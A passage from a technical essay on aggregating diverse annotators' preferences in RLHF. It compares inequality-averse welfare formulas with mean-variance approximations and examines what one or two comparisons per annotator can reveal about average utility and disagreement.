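| Response E | 1.5 for 80%, 4 for 20% | 1.5 | 1.90 | 1.83 | 1.70 |
| Approximation for all three | | | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.50 |

E ranks first and C last in every column under the true formulas. The errors for B and E are small enough that a developer might accept them. For C, the approximation at $\epsilon = 1$ gives 1.75, although C's geometric mean is zero.

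The error comes mainly from the people with the least utility. At $\epsilon = 1$, $f$ is the logarithm, which falls without limit as utility approaches zero. The parabola that replaces it falls only gently, and its value at zero equals the logarithm's value at about 0.45. The approximation in effect treats the worst-off fifth of C's annotators as if they had almost half a unit more utility than they do. Kolm's exponential stays finite at zero, so its error for C is much smaller.

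Variance also gives no special priority to the worst off. Moving 0.1 units of utility from someone with 2 to someone with 1 reduces variance by as much as moving 0.1 from someone with 12 to someone with 11, whereas Atkinson's and Kolm's formulas both give more weight to the first transfer. But variance does satisfy the transfer principle, so if two responses have the same mean and one has the higher Lorenz curve throughout, that response also has the lower variance and the approximations rank the pair correctly. With equal means, they can misrank a pair only when the curves cross, as they do for every pair among B, C and E. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* draws a parallel between Atkinson's result on crossing curves and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's work on risk, which showed that variance can be a misleading measure of risk for similar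 reasons.

The approximation's largest possible error depends on the lowest utility anyone can have. The next table gives the lowest value each formula can take when the mean is 2 and the variance is 1.

| Lowest utility that anyone can have | Atkinson, $\epsilon = 1$, is at least | Kolm, $\kappa = 1$, is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

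The worst case always has two groups, with the lower one at the minimum. (The proof uses a parabola that crosses $f$ at the minimum and touches it at the upper group's utility. This parabola lies on or below $f$ everywhere else, and its average depends only on the mean and variance.) B is the worst case in the first row, and C is in the last. The best case is just under 2 in every row, because a tiny group with very high utility can account for nearly all the variance. If 99% of annotators have utility 1.9 and 1% have utility 12, the mean and variance are about 2 and 1, but the geometric mean is 1.94.

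A developer who knows only that the mean is 2 and the variance is 1 can therefore conclude only that the geometric mean is somewhere from 0 to almost 2. Learning that nobody has a utility below 1 narrows the range to between 1.73 and 2. For Atkinson's formula in particular, finding out how badly a response serves the worst-off people may be more useful than measuring the variance more precisely.

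The approximation's accuracy also depends on the strength of the aversion. For Kolm's formula, it is reliable when $\kappa$ times the standard deviation is well below 1. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the formula puts B, C and E within 0.003 of the approximation, 1.95. This $\kappa$ is about the value that fits the life-satisfaction survey by Layard and Oparina, assuming that a unit of utility is worth a point on the survey's scale. At $\kappa = 4$, B's true value is 1.17, but the approximation gives 0, which is lower than anyone's utility.

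### Evidence from investment

Economists have tested similar approximations on financial data, where an investor wants the best average outcome after allowing for risk. In 1979, Haim Levy and Harry Markowitz used actual records of returns and a range of utility functions to test how well an investor would do by choosing with only the mean and variance of each option. *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984) reports that the investor in their study usually did very well, and extends the question from a finite list of options to all the portfolios an investor could build.

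*Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* tested the logarithm, which corresponds to Atkinson's formula at $\epsilon = 1$. It used historical returns on securities to compare portfolios that maximised average logarithmic utility with portfolios that maximised a suitable combination of mean and variance. The approximations were very good in all cases, and many of the best portfolios were virtually identical. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, added the third-order term and found that the composition of the best portfolio barely changed.

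These results bear on a disagreement about when mean–variance methods are legitimate. McGraw Hill's text states that they make sense in only two special cases: normal returns with exponential utility, which is Kolm's exact case, and quadratic utility with any returns. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, calls a similar view a "common mistake" because it treats sufficient conditions as necessary. He holds that, in practice, what matters is whether a careful choice among the options with the best combinations of mean and variance comes close to maximising expected utility. A method can pass this test even if it gets every value slightly wrong, as long as the errors don't change which option ranks first.

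Markowitz's standard is also the right one for choosing between responses, but the financial evidence doesn't show that language models would meet it. Investments usually vary much less, relative to their average, than the utilities in the running example, where the standard deviation is 50% of the mean for B, C and E. Suppose an investor's final wealth has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and its distribution has the shape of C, B or E. The geometric means are then 97.4, 98.0 and 98.3 respectively, and the approximation gives 98 for all three.

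A developer could shrink that percentage by adding 100 to everyone's utilities. The approximation to Atkinson's formula would become extremely accurate, but the inequality penalty would fall from 0.25 to less than 0.005. An accurate approximation may therefore only mean that the chosen zero has made inequality almost irrelevant.

Portfolios are also blends of the same assets, which tends to make their distributions alike. A language model's possible responses are separate texts, and one may mildly annoy half its readers while another serves a few very badly. To repeat Levy and Markowitz's test for RLHF, researchers would need to know a group of people's utilities in detail, then check whether the mean and variance select the same responses as the full distribution.

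### Improvements that lower the score

A developer could maximise risk-adjusted welfare, the mean minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation, instead of the Atkinson or Kolm criteria. This needs no approximation, but it has the serious defect that it can favour a response that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose that one response gives every annotator a utility of 1 and another gives half of them 1 and the other half 5. The second has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so with $\alpha = 1.5$ it scores $3 - 1.5 \times 2 = 0$, while the first scores 1.

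This result violates the Pareto principle, which requires an outcome to rank higher if it is better for some people and worse for none. Atkinson's and Kolm's formulas never violate it with valid inputs, since a gain to anyone raises both. An egalitarian who sees some good in levelling down might accept a small violation, but here the developer would withhold a benefit of 4 from half the annotators without helping anyone else.

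The violation occurs because a gain to one person raises the mean but can also raise the standard deviation, $s$, enough to lower the score. A small gain lowers the score exactly when the person who receives it is already more than $s/\alpha$ above the mean. In the example, the limit is $3 + 2/1.5 = 4.33$, and the better-off half are above it, at 5. Risk-adjusted welfare is a concave function of people's utilities, so if nobody in an outcome is more than $s/\alpha$ above its mean, no Pareto-worse outcome can have a higher score, however large the losses.

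When a population splits into two halves, each with its own utility level, the upper half is exactly one standard deviation above the mean, so any $\alpha$ up to 1 is safe. The limit can be much lower when fewer people benefit. If all annotators start with the same utility and a response helps a fifth of them equally while leaving the rest unchanged, its score falls whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. If it helps only 1%, the limit is about 0.1.

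A variation on the Pell Grant example illustrates this. Suppose that students from richer families no longer mind reading about the grant, so that mentioning it gives 20% of users a utility of 10 and the rest 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4. With any $\alpha$ above 0.5, risk-adjusted welfare is higher if the response leaves the information out, which gives everyone 0. The penalty is intended to protect the less fortunate, but here it would deprive poorer students of useful information that harms nobody. Kolm's formula at $\kappa = 1$ gives mentioning the grant a positive score, 0.22. Its approximation gives −6, so the variance penalty can violate the Pareto principle as well. That penalty is safe as long as no user's utility is more than $1/\kappa$ above the mean.

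No single positive value of $\alpha$ is safe for populations of every size. One person among $n$ can be as much as $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the largest $\alpha$ that is always safe is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 annotators. Pareto violations are also impossible if utilities are normally distributed for every response. If two normal distributions have different variances, neither response can be at least as good as the other for everyone. A Pareto-better response must therefore have the same variance as the other and a higher mean, so it is ranked higher.

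The defect is easy to overlook. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study how to share resources fairly in systems such as taxi fleets. They require a fairness measure to have four properties, including that it never falls when everybody does at least as well as before. They state that the mean minus a penalty has all four if the penalty is convex, treats people alike and vanishes under perfect equality. The standard deviation meets those conditions, but the example with $\alpha = 1.5$ shows the claim is false when the penalty is large. The mistake doesn't undermine their main theorem, whose argument relies on the other three properties.

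One measure that Tu and colleagues list avoids the problem. It is the mean minus the mean times the Gini coefficient, an index of income inequality. This equals the average of the lower utility in a randomly chosen pair of people, so it cannot fall when someone gains. It is 1.5 for B and 1.6 for C and E, although all three responses have the same mean and variance. A developer therefore cannot compute it from those two numbers alone.

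Risk-adjusted welfare also magnifies errors in the estimated moments, because it uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Suppose embeddings have length at most 1 and the estimates of both moments are accurate to within 0.01. By the calculation in Ge and colleagues' proof, the variance could then be off by as much as 0.03 and the standard deviation by 0.17, which is a lot when utilities lie between −1 and 1. Kolm's approximation uses the variance directly, so at $\kappa = 1$ the error in its penalty is at most 0.015.

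### Using more than two moments

Adding the third cumulant to Kolm's approximation at $\kappa = 1$ changes the scores of C, B and E from 1.50 each to 1.25, 1.50 and 1.75. Their true values are 1.33, 1.57 and 1.70, so the extra term puts them in the right order. Atkinson's approximation improves less. Its next term is $\epsilon(1+\epsilon)c_3/(6m^2)$, which at $\epsilon = 1$ lowers C's score from 1.75 to 1.63, still far from the true value of 0.

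Adding more terms does not always improve the approximation to Atkinson's formula, because the approximation is based on the behaviour of $f$ at the mean. For the logarithm, and for most other values of $\epsilon$, more terms make the fit worse for anyone with more than twice the mean utility. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem for Nash welfare, which they define as the average logarithm of utility, by fitting a polynomial to the logarithm over the whole range of possible utilities. They build it from Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that spreads the error over the range instead of letting it accumulate at the ends.

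A polynomial of degree $k$ contains powers of utility up to $u^k$, so its average depends only on the first $k$ moments. If the polynomial is within some distance of the logarithm for every possible utility, its average is within the same distance of Nash welfare. Ge and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{(h - 1)^{k+1}}{(k + 1)\,(h + 1)^{k}}$$

where $h$ is the square root of $r$, the highest possible utility divided by the lowest. (Their theorem prints the inverse ratio, but the proof needs this one. With the printed ratio and two moments, the bound on the error would be negative.)

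| Highest utility divided by lowest | Error with 2 moments | With 4 moments | With 10 moments | Moments needed for an error below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | under 0.0001 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.025 | 0.0002 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 17 |

The errors are in log units, so an error of 0.02 changes the geometric mean by about 2%, an error of 0.17 by up to 18%, and an error of 2.0 by a factor of more than 7. With two moments, a developer can estimate Nash welfare well if nobody gets more than three times as much utility as anyone else. If the ratio could be 100, the bound is almost useless. For response C the ratio is infinite, and no number of moments gives a finite bound.

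These are worst-case limits, and the actual error may be much smaller. But Ge and colleagues also show that no fixed number of moments determines the rest. For any $k$, they construct two populations of annotators whose first $k$ moments match but whose next moment differs. They acknowledge that their methods may need many moments, and high moments are unwieldy. For an embedding with 1,000 coordinates, the second moment is a matrix with a million entries, while the fourth has a trillion, many of them repeated.

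Kolm's formula is easier to approximate because the exponential is finite everywhere, so the error of a well-chosen polynomial eventually shrinks faster than it does for the logarithm. The number of moments needed depends on $\kappa$ times the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility doesn't change that gap.

The bound for Nash welfare, by contrast, depends on where the developer sets the zero of the utility scale. For response B, the ratio of the highest utility to the lowest is 3. Subtracting 0.9 from every utility wouldn't change any comparison, but the ratio would become $2.1/0.1 = 21$, and the two-moment error bound would rise from 0.02 to 0.49.

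## One comparison per annotator

Most preference datasets don't record who made which choice, so a developer has to treat every label as coming from a different, anonymous person. Under the Bradley–Terry model, more labels can then reveal only one thing about two responses, which is how often a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big]$$

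The subscript $i$ means that the average runs over annotators. These win rates generally don't determine the variance of utility, and may not determine average utility either.

### Why the variance disappears

In the running example, half the annotators prefer response A by 1 and half prefer response B by 1, so B wins 50% of its comparisons with A. B would also win 50% if everyone were indifferent, or if every preference were ten times as strong, because $\sigma(d) + \sigma(-d) = 1$ for every utility difference $d$. The variance of the utility difference is 1 in the running example, 0 if everyone is indifferent, and 100 if preferences are ten times as strong.

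Uneven splits are ambiguous too. A response that everyone prefers by 0.45 wins 61% of its comparisons. So does a response that half the annotators prefer by 3 while the other half prefer the alternative by 1. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, express the trade-off as an approximation. If $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the utility difference, the win rate is about

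$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,v$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative when $m$ is positive, so disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%. Each pair of responses thus gives one equation with two unknowns. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about annotators, no M-estimator can reliably recover $v$, even with unlimited data. (An M-estimator chooses its parameters by minimising an average loss over the data, as most machine learning does.) A reward model can still output a variance for each response, but that variance has to rest partly on assumptions that go beyond the data. Shirali and colleagues' solution is to link two labels from the same person.

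Combining answers about many pairs does not always resolve the ambiguity, even though the linear utility model connects them. In a counterexample from Ge and colleagues, half the annotators have types concentrated around some vector and the other half around its opposite. The two halves disagree about every question, so every question splits 50–50 regardless of the vector.

Suppose the camps disagree about length, with types close to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. A response with embedding $(0, 1)$ then has a utility of about 1 for one camp and −1 for the other, so its variance is about 1. A response with embedding $(1, 0)$ has a utility of about 0 for everyone, so its variance is about 0. If the camps disagree about accuracy instead, with types close to $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the two variances swap. Risk-adjusted welfare therefore ranks these responses in opposite orders in the two populations,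 even though both populations give the same answers.

The counterexample depends on annotators whose tastes are exact opposites. Two such annotators always split their votes between the two responses, so replacing them with a different pair of opposites changes no win rate. These replacements are the only changes that leave every win rate the same if annotators make no errors, all types have the same length, and the developer can ask about every direction in the embedding space. If 10% of annotators belong to such pairs, unlimited data would determine the second moment of utility to within 0.1 for any response whose embedding has length 1. If nobody has an exact opposite, the data would determine the whole distribution.

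The running example is a case of this kind, because all its annotators value accuracy. Suppose one response has one more unit of accuracy than another. Every annotator chooses it unless the lengths differ by more than one unit. If it is longer by more than that, the half who dislike length switch to the other response, and if it is shorter by more than that, the half who like length switch. One answer from each of many annotators would therefore reveal both groups.

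In practice, annotators make errors that blur the switching points, and their tastes vary along many more than two dimensions. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) reports that the error of general methods for this kind of problem shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ choices and $d$ dimensions. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data, and language model embeddings have thousands of dimensions.

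Because every type has length 1, the variances along all the axes add up to 1 minus the squared length of the average type. A developer who knows the average type therefore knows the total disagreement, but not which responses cause it.

### How the average can disappear too

Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal win rates can also conceal different averages.

| Population | Win rate of $y$ | Average utility difference |
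|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| 80% choose $y$ with probability 0.6, 20% with probability 0.1 | 50% | −0.12 |
| 80% choose $y$ with probability 0.4, 20% with probability 0.9 | 50% | +0.12 |

A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a utility difference of 0.41, and a probability of 0.1 to −2.20. The average in the second row is therefore $0.8 \times 0.41 - 0.2 \times 2.20$, or about −0.12. The logistic curve flattens out, so the minority's strong dislike lowers the win rate less than proportionally. Halpern and colleagues note that such examples exist unless the choice probability is linear in the utility difference.

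Shirali and colleagues prove a stronger result by diluting a population with indifferent people. If everyone prefers $y$ by 1, it wins 73% of the time. If 10% prefer it by 10 and the rest are indifferent, the average difference is still 1 but the win rate is 55%. If 1% prefer it by 100, the win rate is 50.5%. With further dilution, the data become almost indistinguishable from data from a population in which nobody cares. Even a developer who knew that the average difference was 1 couldn't say how many comparisons it would take to find out which response people prefer on average.

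Error-free choices are no better when there are only two responses. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users prefer the response that omits the grant information, whether the grant is worth 10 or 1,000 to the other 20%, so we can't infer its value from the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this limitation to prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

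### How linear utilities restore the average

Ge and colleagues nevertheless prove that one comparison per annotator can identify the average type, and therefore the average utility of every response. They assume that utilities are linear and that all types have length 1. They also assume that, for any direction in the embedding space, the developer can find a prompt and two responses whose embeddings differ in that direction. Their main result also assumes that annotators make no errors.

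The proof starts with a single annotator of type $\theta$ who answers questions in every direction $q$ equally often. Average the directions, counting $q$ if the annotator prefers the first response and zero otherwise. The result must point along $\theta$, because rotating the questions around $\theta$ changes neither the set of questions nor the answers, so the average cannot lean to one side. Its length must also be the same for every annotator, since a rotation can turn any type into any other. Therefore

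$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \geq 0\}\; q\big] = c_d\,\theta, \qquad c_d \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging both sides over annotators gives $c_d$ times the average type. It makes no difference to this average whether one person answers many questions or many people answer one each. The developer can ask each annotator about one random direction, average the results and divide by $c_d$.

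Dividing by such a small number magnifies the noise. In 1,000 dimensions, each recorded preference for the first response becomes a vector of length 79, whereas the average type has a length of at most 1. Ge and colleagues show that estimating the average type in $d$ dimensions to within an error of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ annotators. In 1,000 dimensions, the estimator just described needs about 314,000 annotators for a typical error of 0.1 and 31 million for an error of 0.01.

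The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal lengths. An annotator who cared ten times as much about everything would give the same error-free answers, so the estimate treats everyone's overall strength of feeling as equal. The assumption takes the place of the information about intensity that the Pell Grant votes lacked.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, linear utilities allow another method that doesn't need equal lengths. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line:

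$$\sigma(d) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{d}{4} - \tfrac{d^3}{48} + \cdots$$

where $d$ is now a utility difference. When two responses are nearly tied for everyone, the win rate is therefore about one half plus a quarter of the average difference. Aouad and colleagues note that the average type is identifiable if the data include small differences in every direction. The variance remains hidden, because the expansion has no squared term.

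These close comparisons carry a weak signal. Suppose that, for the second population in the table, the developer finds two responses whose embeddings differ in the same direction but by a tenth as much. All the utility differences shrink to a tenth, and $y$ now wins 49.7% of the time instead of 50%, which correctly indicates that its average utility is lower. But the developer would need about 125,000 such comparisons before the gap from 50% was twice its standard error.

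### What the fitted reward ranks

Standard RLHF uses neither method. It fits one reward, which in the ideal case ranks responses by their Borda score, the average win rate against other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators make no errors, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in each annotator's ranking. The response an annotator likes least therefore counts the same whether or not they find it disastrous.

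Aouad and colleagues find a similar effect when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. If utilities are linear and the embedding differences are normally distributed, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of annotators' types. Each weight is the typical variance of that person's choices, so RLHF gives the least weight to the people with the strongest preferences. For example, an annotator who is indifferent between two responses has a choice variance of 0.25, while one with a utility difference of 4 has a variance of 0.018.

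Unlike inequality-averse welfare functions, Borda scores discount both very high and very low utilities. They may therefore favour an equal response in one case and a very unequal one in another, as two of Shirali and colleagues' examples show.

In the first, three equally large groups judge summaries. A medium-length summary is worth 1 to everyone. A short one is worth 4 to one group and 0 to the others, and a long one is worth 4 to a different group and 0 to the others. The medium summary has the lowest average, 1 compared with 1.33 for the other two, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of them and so gets the highest reward. It also ranks first under Kolm's formula at $\kappa = 1$, where it scores 1 and the short and long summaries score 0.40.

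In the second example, 90% of annotators slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The majority's utility from this response is 1 and the minority's is −10, whereas the alternative gives both groups 0.5. The offensive response wins 56% of comparisons and so gets the higher reward, although its average utility is −0.1 and its score under Kolm's formula is −7.7.

The Borda ranking also depends on how often the developer samples each response for comparison, even with unlimited data. Suppose that two equally large groups judge three responses. Response A is worth 6 to the first group and 3 to the second, B is worth 1 to the first and 9 to the second, and C is worth 4 to both. The fitted reward ranks B above A when C makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, but ranks A above B when C makes up 4%.

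To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. In 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking. In half of those questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough.

### How much average utility a developer can lose

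Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a method's distortion. This is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. They place utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_i(y) - u_i(y')))$, where a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. With one comparison per annotator, no method can guarantee a distortion below

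$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

however many annotators the developer recruits. The bound is 1.08 for $\eta = 1$, 2.5 for $\eta = 5$ and 5.0 for $\eta = 10$. It rises with consistency because annotators who almost always choose their favourite reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best response. For $\eta = 10$, suppose 4.8% of annotators get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The remaining 95.2% get 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. Every win rate is 50%, so the data don't distinguish the special response from the rest. But its average utility is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of any other response. If there are many responses, a method that can only guess will almost always miss the special one.

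Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the best possible distortion guarantee. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy, and it doesn't use a reward. RLHF does worse, even if it can move freely from the starting model. In that case its distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and at most of order $\eta^2$. Gölz and colleagues show that when RLHF has to stay close to the starting model, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

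Later work is more favourable to RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses that annotators compare and the distribution that the starting model generates. When the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards has distortion of order $\eta$, the best possible up to a constant factor. When they differ, the loss in a representative case also grows in proportion to the logarithm of the largest ratio between them. A developer can therefore avoid the worst losses by having annotators compare responses drawn from the starting model.

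*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to groups. Its algorithm needs one comparison per user and a record of which groups each user belongs to, and it can give different groups different responses. The guarantee then holds for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

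All these guarantees concern average utility, within a group or across the population, and the average can be high even when utilities are very unequal. The special response in the proof gives 95.2% of annotators zero utility. With utilities between 0 and 1, Kolm's formula at $\kappa = 10$ gives it a score of 0.005 and the others 0.0095, so a judge that averse to inequality would prefer the others. The ratio also depends on where the zero of utility is set. Adding 1 to every utility in that example would reduce the ratio from 5 to 1.04 without changing anyone's choices.

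### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a simple change to reward fitting that recovers the ranking by average utility if annotators' utility differences between any two responses are spread symmetrically around their average. For every annotator whose preference for one response over the other is stronger than average by some amount, another's must be weaker by the same amount. The response with the higher average utility then wins more than half of its comparisons with the other. This condition is weaker than the one under which Siththaranjan and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF ranks by average utility, because it allows some responses to divide people more than others.

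The sign estimator therefore picks the reward that agrees with the most recorded choices, regardless of how far apart it scores the two options. With linear utilities, it recovers the direction of the average type but not its length. Its error shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. A loss that counts agreements changes in jumps, so standard training methods can't minimise it directly. Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

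They tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear utility to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average types was 63° for standard RLHF and 41° for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average, from about 12% to 8%. The simulated population did not have to satisfy the symmetry condition, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on it. However, GPT-4o-mini's estimates may understate how much real people differ.

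The condition fails when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the Pell Grant example, the sign estimator would omit the information, just as standard RLHF does. Even when symmetry holds, it does not limit the variance. A population of indifferent people satisfies it, and so does one that splits evenly between utility differences of 10 and −10.

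## Two comparisons per annotator

If a developer records which answers came from the same annotator, even without knowing who the annotator is, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the second moment of utility. Ge and colleagues prove this for linear utilities, and also prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of annotators' types.

### Asking the same question twice

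In the simplest version, each annotator answers the same question twice. Suppose everyone chooses response $y$ over $y'$ with probability 0.5, independently each time. Then 25% of annotators choose $y$ both times. Now suppose half the annotators choose $y$ with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Single answers still split 50–50, but the share who choose $y$ both times rises to $(0.81 + 0.01)/2$, or 41%.

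Write $p_i$ for annotator $i$'s probability of choosing $y$. The share who choose $y$ twice is the average of $p_i^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = P(y \text{ both times}) - P(y)^2$$

In the second population this is $0.41 - 0.25 = 0.16$, which is the variance of 0.9 and 0.1 around 0.5. In the running example, where half the annotators prefer response B by 1 and half prefer response A by 1, about 30% would choose B twice.

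Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, use coins to illustrate how two flips per coin can reveal a good deal about a large collection, though very little about any one coin. Suppose we flip each coin twice without knowing its bias. If heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails each turn up a quarter of the time, almost every coin must be close to fair, because biased coins would produce more matching pairs.

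Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that comparing two disagreement rates gives the same information. In the population with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 50% of the time, but an annotator contradicts their own earlier answer 18% of the time. The gap of 32 percentage points is exactly twice the variance of $p$, and a gap of zero would mean that all the disagreement was momentary noise.

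Repeating a comparison can't distinguish annotators who waver between two responses from those who have no preference and pick one only because the form requires it, since both groups answer randomly. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer can measure the second group by letting people abstain, but can't tell from abstentions alone how much of the remaining disagreement is stable. A developer who wants to measure both has to repeat comparisons and allow abstentions.

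### From choice probabilities to utilities

Repeated answers reveal the spread of choice probabilities, not the spread of utilities. The two populations below would give the same answers to a repeated question. The last column lists the utility differences calculated from the probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model.

| Probability of choosing $y$ | Choose $y$ once | Choose $y$ twice | Variance of utility difference |
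|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 50% | 41% | 4.8 |
| 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 for a third each | 50% | 41% | 14.1 |

The variance of utility is almost three times as large in the second population, because the logistic curve is flat near probabilities of 0 and 1, where a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in utility. More answers per person would distinguish these two populations, but only gradually. Tian and colleagues show that $t$ answers per person carry information about only the first $t$ moments of the choice probabilities. Even with unlimited people, the best achievable error in the estimated distribution shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$.

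Another difficulty is that annotators can remember their first answer. If nobody in a population had a preference, and everyone answered at random the first time and then repeated that answer, 50% would choose $y$ twice and the population would look completely polarised.

To limit this effect, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. The comparisons were between responses to questions that the participants had previously asked ChatGPT. They preferred the same response as before 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If every comparison were equally clear-cut and nobody switched to a tie, a 68% rate would mean that people chose their usual favourite 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

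Ten people are a small sample, and because each judged different questions, the figures don't show how much people differ from one another. But they suggest that annotators contradict themselves too often for a developer to treat each answer as exact.

Repetition also requires many answers, because what the developer learns applies to only one pair of responses. Saravanan and colleagues measure stable disagreement with a variable that runs from 0 to 1. By their conservative bound, estimating it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 repeated pairs of answers and 14,000 single answers for every question. Their tests used only simulated data. A preference dataset with thousands of questions would need some way to pool what annotators reveal about different responses.

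### Asking two different questions

The linear utility model provides one. In this model, a response with embedding $\phi$ is worth $\theta_i \cdot \phi$ to an annotator of type $\theta_i$. When the annotator compares two responses, the answer depends only on $q$, the difference between their embeddings. The answer is "yes" if the annotator chooses the first response, which happens when $\theta_i \cdot q \geq 0$. The length of $q$ doesn't affect the answer, so a question is in effect a direction in the embedding space. As in the case of one comparison, Ge and colleagues assume that all types have length 1 and that the developer can find a prompt and two responses for every direction.

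They use hypothetical answers to two unrelated prompts to illustrate what a second question adds. 40% of annotators choose the first response both times, 31% choose the second response both times, and the other 29% switch. If the developer had asked different people about each prompt, the data would show only that the first response won 53% of the time for one prompt and 56% for the other. The share of annotators who would choose the first response both times could then be anything from 9% to 53%. If tastes on the two prompts were unrelated, it would be about 30%. The 40% figure shows that people who choose the first response to one prompt are more likely to choose the first response to the other.

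To turn such joint answers into the second moment, the developer asks each annotator about two directions, $q_1$ and $q_2$, drawn at random and independently. For one annotator, averaging a random direction $q$ over all possible questions, and counting it as zero when the answer is no, gives $c_d\,\theta$. This is the result that identifies the average type from single comparisons. The constant is

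$$c_d = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big((d+1)/2\big)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. It equals $1/\pi$ in two dimensions and shrinks as the number of dimensions, $d$, grows. Because the developer draws the two directions independently, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_1, q_2}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{yes to both}\}\; q_1 q_2^{\top}\big] = (c_d\,\theta)(c_d\,\theta)^{\top} = c_d^2\,\theta\theta^{\top}$$

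Here $q_1 q_2^{\top}$ is the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$th entry of $q_1$ times the $b$th entry of $q_2$. The second-moment matrix $M$ is the average of $\theta\theta^{\top}$ across annotators, so averaging both sides over the population and dividing by the constant gives

$$M = \frac{1}{c_d^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{yes to both}\}\; q_1 q_2^{\top}\big]$$

Each annotator contributes one pair of answers. The mean and variance of utility for any response then follow from the average type and $M$.

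### A case in two dimensions

Consider again two populations of exact opposites, which single comparisons can't distinguish. In the first, half the annotators have type $(1, 0)$ and half have type $(-1, 0)$. In the second, half have type $(0, 1)$ and half have type $(0, -1)$. Suppose each annotator answers two questions, one in the direction 45° above the horizontal axis and one in the direction 45° below it.

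| Type | Question at +45° | Question at −45° |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | yes | yes |
| $(-1, 0)$ | no | no |
| $(0, 1)$ | yes | no |
| $(0, -1)$ | no | yes |

Half the first population says yes to both questions. Nobody in the second population does.

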